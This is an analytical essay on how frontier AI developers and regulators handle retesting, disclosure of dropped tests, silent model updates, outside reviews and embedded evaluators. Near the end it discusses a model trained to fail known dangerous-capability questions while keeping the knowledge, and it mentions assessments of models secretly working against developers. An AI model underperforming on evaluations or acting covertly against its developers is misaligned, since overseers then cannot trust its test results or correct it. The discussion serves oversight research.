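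Under its current policy, Anthropic promises to publish a redacted Risk Report every three to six months, covering the risks of its models as a whole. When it releases a model that is significantly more capable than those in the last Risk Report, it has to discuss how the new model changes the analysis. This is the closest any of the three policies comes to requiring a comparison with the previous report, but Anthropic only has to compare the risks, not the list of tests. The policy also no longer has the fixed retest trigger from earlier versions.

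All three policies let the company judge whether a new version is different enough to need more work. This can become circular, because a company may not know that a model has become better at virology until it tests the model on virology. The EU's lighter-touch evaluations are a reasonable solution, because a developer that runs a simple biology test at fixed intervals can use the results to decide whether it needs a more extensive one.

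### Arguments about cost, confidentiality and fixed lists

Developers can fairly argue that fully retesting every release would take too much time. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July 2026, updated versions in August, GPT-6 Astra and two smaller models in September, and GPT-6.2 in November. These four releases came within about 93 working days. A separate 20-day assessment for each would take 80 of those days, leaving evaluation teams little time to build harder tests. The Code's drafters partly accept this argument. In a recital on proportionality, Samwald and colleagues write that developers need not duplicate assessments that are still appropriate.

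The work involved is a much weaker argument against disclosing a skipped test than against running it. The developer already knows which model it last tested and why it thinks the old result still applies, so it can write this down in a few sentences. If the explanation takes much longer, the developer probably had not worked out a justification before the release.

Confidentiality is a better reason to withhold some of the information. The questions in a biological weapons test could help an attacker, as could a detailed account of what a model got wrong. Companies also have legitimate trade secrets. The EU therefore gives the AI Office nearly everything and the public very little. That works only if the AI Office has enough experts to study the reports. The drafters wanted its AI safety unit to grow to 100 people, and warned that the office seemed to lack the capacity even to follow trends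 in frontier AI.

Neither reason applies to most of the information a reader needs to notice a dropped test. A developer can publish a biology test's name, the date and the model version without revealing any of the questions. Companies already name most of their tests in system cards, so adding that one was not repeated would seldom reveal anything new.

Tests such as Zero Energy become saturated faster than a legislature could replace them, which is a strong argument against putting a fixed list of tests in law. Developers would also have every reason to train for the tests on the list, and the list would miss dangers that nobody had thought of when writing it. Supporters of a fixed list argue that it would make models comparable and stop developers from choosing only the tests that suit them.

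If the law instead requires only "state-of-the-art" or "appropriate" tests, it keeps up with the technology, but coverage drift becomes hard to challenge because developers can defend each change as an improvement. Regulators could avoid both problems by letting developers choose their tests and requiring them to list every change from the previous model's report. The EU already requires such a log when a developer updates a report or a framework, so extending it to successive models would be a small step.

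Regulators can use evidence from after a model's release as well as tests done before it. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* reports that in July 2026 the AI Office and the Code's signatories discussed using information on how people use models. Such information could complement pre-release evaluations, for example by revealing that an update has made a model easier to misuse. It is a poor substitute for a biology test, because a regulator would want to know about a model's skill with viruses before people use the model.

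### The rules compared

| Rule | Must a new model be tested? | May a related result replace a test? | Must the developer justify that? | Must it state changes in its tests? | Who sees the answers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code (signatories) | Yes, before release and after material changes | Yes, if still appropriate | Yes | Within one model's report, but not from one model to the next | AI Office in full, public in summary |
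| California SB 53 | As the developer's framework provides | Not ruled out | No specific duty | No, only changes to the framework | Public, with redactions |
| New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | Much as in California | Not ruled out | No specific duty known | No specific duty known | Public and the state regulator |
| Illinois SB 315 (audits from 2028) | Much as in California | Not ruled out | No specific duty known | No specific duty known | Public, and auditors in more detail |
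| Anthropic's policy | No fixed retest rule | Yes | Only as part of the overall risk analysis | Changes in risk, not in tests | Public, with redactions |
| OpenAI's policy | If it could plausibly reach a new threshold | Yes, otherwise | Reasons for major deployments | No | Public, with redactions |
| Google DeepMind's policy | At first release and after material gains | Yes, otherwise | No fixed public duty | No | Public, to the extent Google chooses |

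Suppose a large developer that has signed the EU Code releases a model in December 2026. The model scores 47% on the company's main biology test, where the cut-off is 50%. In February 2027 the company releases an update with extra training in scientific reasoning. The updated model scores two points higher on general benchmarks. The company doesn't rerun any biology tests, and writes in the system card that the updated model "remains below" the company's biology threshold.

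The company would struggle to defend this in the EU. The earlier score was only three points below the cut-off, and better scientific reasoning could easily raise it by that much. The update may well count as a material change, which would require a new assessment and an updated report before release. The extra training also makes it hard to treat the update as similarly safe, because it is a known difference that could foreseeably increase the risk. Under the online wording of the Code, the company would also need to run at least a quick biology benchmark. If it went ahead anyway, the AI Office would see what reasoning it gave, if any.

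In California, the company would have to publish a report only if it decided that the update was a substantial modification. The report would have to summarise the company's risk assessments, but would not have to say that the biology results came from the December model. The company's framework would determine whether it had to rerun the tests. A framework like OpenAI's would probably require new tests, because a model three points below the cut-off has a plausible chance of reaching it. Under one like Google DeepMind's, the company could argue that a two-point gain was not material.

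New York's law would be in force by then, but would probably lead to the same result unless the Department of Financial Services had made a stricter rule. In Illinois, auditors would not start work until 2028. They could then establish that nobody had rerun the tests, and would have to judge whether the framework had required a rerun.

A member of the public reading the system card in February would see the biology rating worded as it was in December. If the company had written "last tested on the December version, at 47%", they could have seen at once that the rating needed a new test.

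## Reporting formats and outside checks that reveal a missing test

Readers can spot a missing test only if a report lists the same few facts about every test, including tests the developer did not repeat. The record below does this for the company in the previous example, which updated its model in February without rerunning its biology test. The number of questions, the conditions and the company's reason are invented.

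| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Released model | February 2027 update |
| Tested model | December 2026 version |
| Test | Main biology test, version 2, 300 questions, cut-off 50% |
| Conditions | Maximum reasoning effort, no tools, safeguards off, one attempt per question |
| Who ran it | The company's own staff |
| Result | 47%, carried over from the tested model |
| Why there is no new result | General benchmark scores rose by only two points |

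The first two rows show that nobody has tested the update. Readers can use the test's version and conditions to tell which other scores are comparable, and the number of questions to work out how precise the score is. With 300 questions, a score of 47% has a margin of error of almost 6 points, so even the December version may have been above the cut-off. The last row gives the reason for the missing test, so readers can question it. If the company had retired the test, it would use this row to explain why and name any replacement.

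An empty field needs a label as well, such as "not run", "run but not published" or "not applicable".

### How the main reporting formats treat gaps

Researchers have proposed several standard formats for evaluation reports. Each format captures some of the facts above, although tracking dropped tests was not its main purpose.

Staufer and colleagues designed *audit cards* to record the context of an evaluation. They based the template on 25 earlier papers and refined it in interviews with ten experts. An audit card covers who the evaluators are, what they tested and how, what access and resources they had, how the developer chose and paid them, and who reviewed their work. The evaluators also give their justifications, assumptions and limitations. When the team graded 20 existing reports against this template, the reports scored lowest on how evaluators were chosen and paid, averaging 0.15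 out of 2.

Audit card grading rewards openness about gaps. Evaluators get full marks for the item on review if they state that nobody reviewed their work and justify this. But an audit card describes an evaluation that took place, so if a developer drops a test, there is no new card. Readers would have to notice the gap from an earlier card, which should state whether the evaluators planned to repeat the test.

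*EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) proposes a much shorter format, which developers would fill in at release and display wherever people get the model. It lists the ability each benchmark is meant to test, the metric, and the scores with and without special prompting. The researchers made sample cards for three popular models and struggled to find consistent details. On their card for an OLMo 2 model, six of the nine capability tests have "N.A" in place of the score for plain prompting. Readers can see that these scores are missing, but they can't tell whether the developer skipped the runs or just didn't publish the results.

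To keep the card quick to write, Dhar and colleagues ask developers to report only the tests they have run, so the card doesn't show when a test has been dropped. This fits poorly with their warning about "compliance washing", in which developers satisfy a rule by making incomplete disclosures. They do want developers to update the card after each major version change or significant fine-tuning, which would let readers compare successive cards.

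*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) is a separate project with a similar name. Its platform gathers published results automatically instead of asking developers to fill in another form. It does this mostly through Every Eval Ever, a shared data format and public repository for evaluation runs. A record in this format can include the score, the settings, and whether the developer or someone else ran the test. The platform adds descriptions of the benchmarks and matches the different names that sources use for the same model.

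The collection covers 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results from 30 organisations. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test is missing. Some settings may have been in the original report but lost when the results were added to the repository. However, where developers and outsiders had both reported the same model on the same benchmark, the developers' records contained none of these settings, while the outsiders' contained about 17% on average.

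Independent checks are also rare. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. In about half of the 181 cases where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the platform's 5% threshold.

Reuel and colleagues display every missing field and count it in a completeness score, but they don't grade developers. Two of their fields could help expose a missing test. One links to a plan that evaluators registered before testing, and the other marks a benchmark or model as deprecated or superseded. Both fields are empty throughout the collection, and without a registered plan, an unpublished run leaves no record.

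| Format | How researchers tested it | How widely people use it | Blank fields | Unreported runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit Cards | Graded 20 existing reports | A proposal | Visible if evaluators explain them | Not recorded |
| EvalCards | Filled in samples for three models | A proposal | "N.A", without a reason | Not recorded |
| Evaluation Cards with Every Eval Ever | Applied it to about 102,000 results and interviewed 12 people | A working platform with results from 30 organisations | Listed and counted | Visible only if someone registered a plan |

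STREAM, which McCaslin and colleagues proposed in 2025, is a narrower standard for how developers report capability evaluations in their model reports, starting with chemical and biological tests. Gaps in these tests are among those that matter most, and a standard for one field can require details that a general form would leave out. Reuel and colleagues class STREAM as a partial reporting framework, without data from individual runs or continuous monitoring of what developers publish. Even if developers follow it, someone still has to compare the biology sections from one release to the next.

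None of the three formats in the table requires a developer to explain why it dropped a test from the previous report. A simple addition would be to start each new report with the previous list of tests and keep every row until the developer enters a new result or explains why there isn't one.

### Whether the tested model is the one people use

A report that lists every test can still mislead readers if the developer has since changed the model. Two audits from 2026 examined whether outsiders can connect a published evaluation to the system a company serves its customers. They call this connection a *chain of custody*, the term used in criminal investigations for the record of who has handled a piece of evidence.

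*The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served* reviewed the public documentation of seven developers and six hosting companies and found that none met its full criterion. To meet it, a provider had to identify the exact version it evaluated, show customers which version they were using, and explain which changes in behaviour would lead to new tests or limit earlier safety claims.

The audit also included small experiments on deployed systems, which found that behaviour could vary with the hosting service, the language of the request and the date. The researchers could not tell what caused the differences, because no public information linked the systems to a particular evaluated version.

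*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examines changes that providers make without telling the public. These include changes to a model's weights, its standing instructions, its safety filters, or the rules for choosing which model answers a request. The paper scores nine developers on up to 29 questions about their public documentation, terms of service and APIs. On average, the developers received 44% of the available points.

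| What the provider does | Providers out of nine |
|---|---|
| Gives models versioned or dated names | 9 |
| Publishes numerical safety results | 7 |
| Publishes safety comparisons between versions | 6 |
| Documents a name that always refers to the same version | 5 |
| Names the evaluated version by an identifier customers can use | 1 (in part) |
| Lets outsiders verify that a served model is the evaluated one | 0 |

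Developers publish many results, but readers cannot be sure which system the results describe. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 refers to "gpt-5-thinking", while customers can select a dated version such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07", and the card does not connect the two names. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" for 19 months while the model behind it went through ten documented releases.

Anthropic came closest to meeting the criterion. It states that it evaluated the final released version of Claude Opus 4.7, but for some dangerous capabilities it reports the highest score from several internal versions, including some without safeguards. This is a cautious way to judge the danger, though readers can't tell how the released version scored on those capabilities.

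The bottom row of the table requires proof, not just a name. A zero there does not mean any company served a different model from the one it tested. Abraham and Bucknall stress that they measured public disclosure, not misconduct. One person did all the scoring, and a co-author then checked the evidence.

Developers could name the tested version in one line of a system card. Proving that this version is the one in use is harder, but Replicate, a hosting company, already labels each deployment with a code calculated from its contents. An evaluator can record the code and check later whether it has changed.

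#### Proposed remedies

Abraham and Bucknall propose three kinds of trigger, each with its own duty:

- A large change in capability or refusals, or a new dangerous ability, would require a full new evaluation.
- A measurable shift in how the model answers a large fixed set of prompts would require updated documentation.
- A change to a component, such as a safety filter or the computing allowed per answer, would require an entry in a log within a set time.

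The last trigger would apply to a "pro" setting, but the developer would only have to log the change, not test it. Abraham and Bucknall give no firm thresholds for the other two triggers and acknowledge that setting those thresholds means deciding which behaviours matter.

They also want legal protection for researchers who run benchmarks in the public interest, because contracts can prevent outsiders from running the missing tests. By their count, six of the nine providers restrict such tests. Only Cohere explicitly bans benchmarking, while the other five ban competing uses in terms that might be broad enough to cover it. Cohere also had one of the two highest disclosure scores, so a company can publish a lot about its models and still forbid others to check it.

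### What outside reviewers add

Reviewers under a confidentiality agreement can see evidence that readers of the public report cannot. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) shows how much this can matter. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. Models had saturated most of Anthropic's tests for this ability, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. It reported that none of them thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the model's tools.

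METR learned from its correspondence with Anthropic that one of the 16 had never directly answered that question. Anthropic thought this person "was clearly answering something different" and had counted the missing answer as a no. METR (2026) treated the miscount as a significant issue in the original version of its review and expected Anthropic to correct the public report.

METR also obtained the survey questions. The lowest estimate staff could choose was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so people who put the chance at 1% or 49% would have given the same answer. Five people had first given a different answer, and Anthropic contacted them individually to ask what they meant. METR saw no sign of strong pressure, but it saw only summaries of the conversations. It recommended adding an option for a chance below 1%, surveying more people and using more neutral wording.

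METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, because of its own tests and because months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model automating such research. It would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's original evidence alone. This is a reason for caution about future models, since nobody will have months of public use to consider when a developer decides whether to release one.

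METR's review covered only one part of Anthropic's report and did not examine the sections on chemical and biological weapons, so METR's agreement does not support those sections. METR has since published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, one on automated research and the other on misaligned behaviour in high-stakes settings.

#### Who can stop a review from being published

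Anthropic had the right to veto publication of METR's review of the February report, but did not use it and made no redactions. METR was free throughout to tell the public that a review was under way. METR wants future agreements to let companies remove sensitive details but not block a whole review.

METR worked under similar terms when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol and could not obtain a reliable time horizon. OpenAI gave METR a version of the model without safeguards and access to the model's unedited reasoning, but its legal and communications teams had to approve METR's post. METR reports that this review did not change its conclusions or tone, and that both sides understood it to be about confidentiality. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

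The public might never know if a company blocked a finding, but a statement about redactions reduces this problem. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that, except where noted, the companies' redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. Readers still have to trust METR, but they know what it claims about the redactions.

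Money and access can also influence a reviewer. According to *Featured Research*, METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, but AI companies provide access and free use of their models. METR could not do most of this work without that access, so it has a reason to stay on good terms with those companies.

### How far companies have carried out their promises on embedded evaluators

An *embedded evaluator* works inside an AI company for an extended period instead of only testing a model before release. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving such evaluators access comparable to an employee's, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. An evaluator with that access could look into missing tests, much like an auditor under the Illinois law.

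Anthropic chose Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly, and that the two companies have run a joint business group since a partnership announced in December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should do no other significant business with the companies they assess. In September, Anthropic said it was still working out what evaluators could see and how they would report.

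Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks, who said that on 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that evaluators it has worked with before control their own conclusions, but that it reserves the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it only wanted to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

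On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks, and Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) lists limits on their access. (Mother Jones' parent organisation has sued OpenAI.)

| Assessor | Task | Known limits |
|---|---|---|
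| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Four months; OpenAI selects the staff and can withhold some information |
| Goodfire | Studying models during training to find and fix problems | "Deep access", with few details |
| METR | Alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than the assessment METR had proposed |
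| Transluce | What OpenAI's own alignment tests miss | Only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved |

This is more access than outside testers usually get, including to some unreleased models and training data, but less than an employee has. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the approved list. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the programme and the choice of assessors but concludes that the programme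 does not fulfil Altman's promise.

Transluce's task is the closest to a search for missing tests, but it covers alignment, not dangerous capabilities. As ITPro describes the programme, nobody is assigned to check whether OpenAI's biology or cybersecurity tests have narrowed between releases.

The investigation of OpenAI's Hugging Face incident shows why time on site matters. METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. According to Reuters, they received a more complete set of the AI agents' transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. The researchers also said that fear of deterring companies from inviting outsiders in future influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report.

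### Training to a public list of tests

Developers who have to report the same tests at every release have a reason to train for them. Scores could then rise without much gain in the ability the tests are meant to measure. Abraham and Bucknall accept that their proposal has this weakness, since a provider could keep a model's answers steady on a known set of prompts while its behaviour changed elsewhere.

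A developer that wants to avoid extra safeguards benefits from a low score on tests of dangerous abilities. It could train a model to refuse or fail the known questions without removing the underlying knowledge. A fixed public test would then make the model look safer than it is, which is worse than making it look more capable than it is.

A public list of tests does not have to include the questions. An outside body could keep a core set private, run it on every release and publish a note each time it changed the set. For example, it might report that version 3 has 322 questions instead of 350 because 28 had appeared online, and that one older model scored 55% on version 2 and 54% on version 3. Readers would then know that the test had continued and roughly how to compare old and new scores, without the note revealing anything about the remaining questions to developers.

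Abraham and Bucknall similarly suggest rotating tests or private questions held by qualified third parties, and expect this to reduce the problem without eliminating it. But a closed model usually runs on its developer's computers, so the developer receives every question during the test. The contract would have to forbid the developer from keeping the questions, and the outside body would still need to replace some of them regularly. Readers also can't check private questions for mistakes, such as the impossible problems that OpenAI found in one of its self-improvement tests, so a second group of experts would have to check them.
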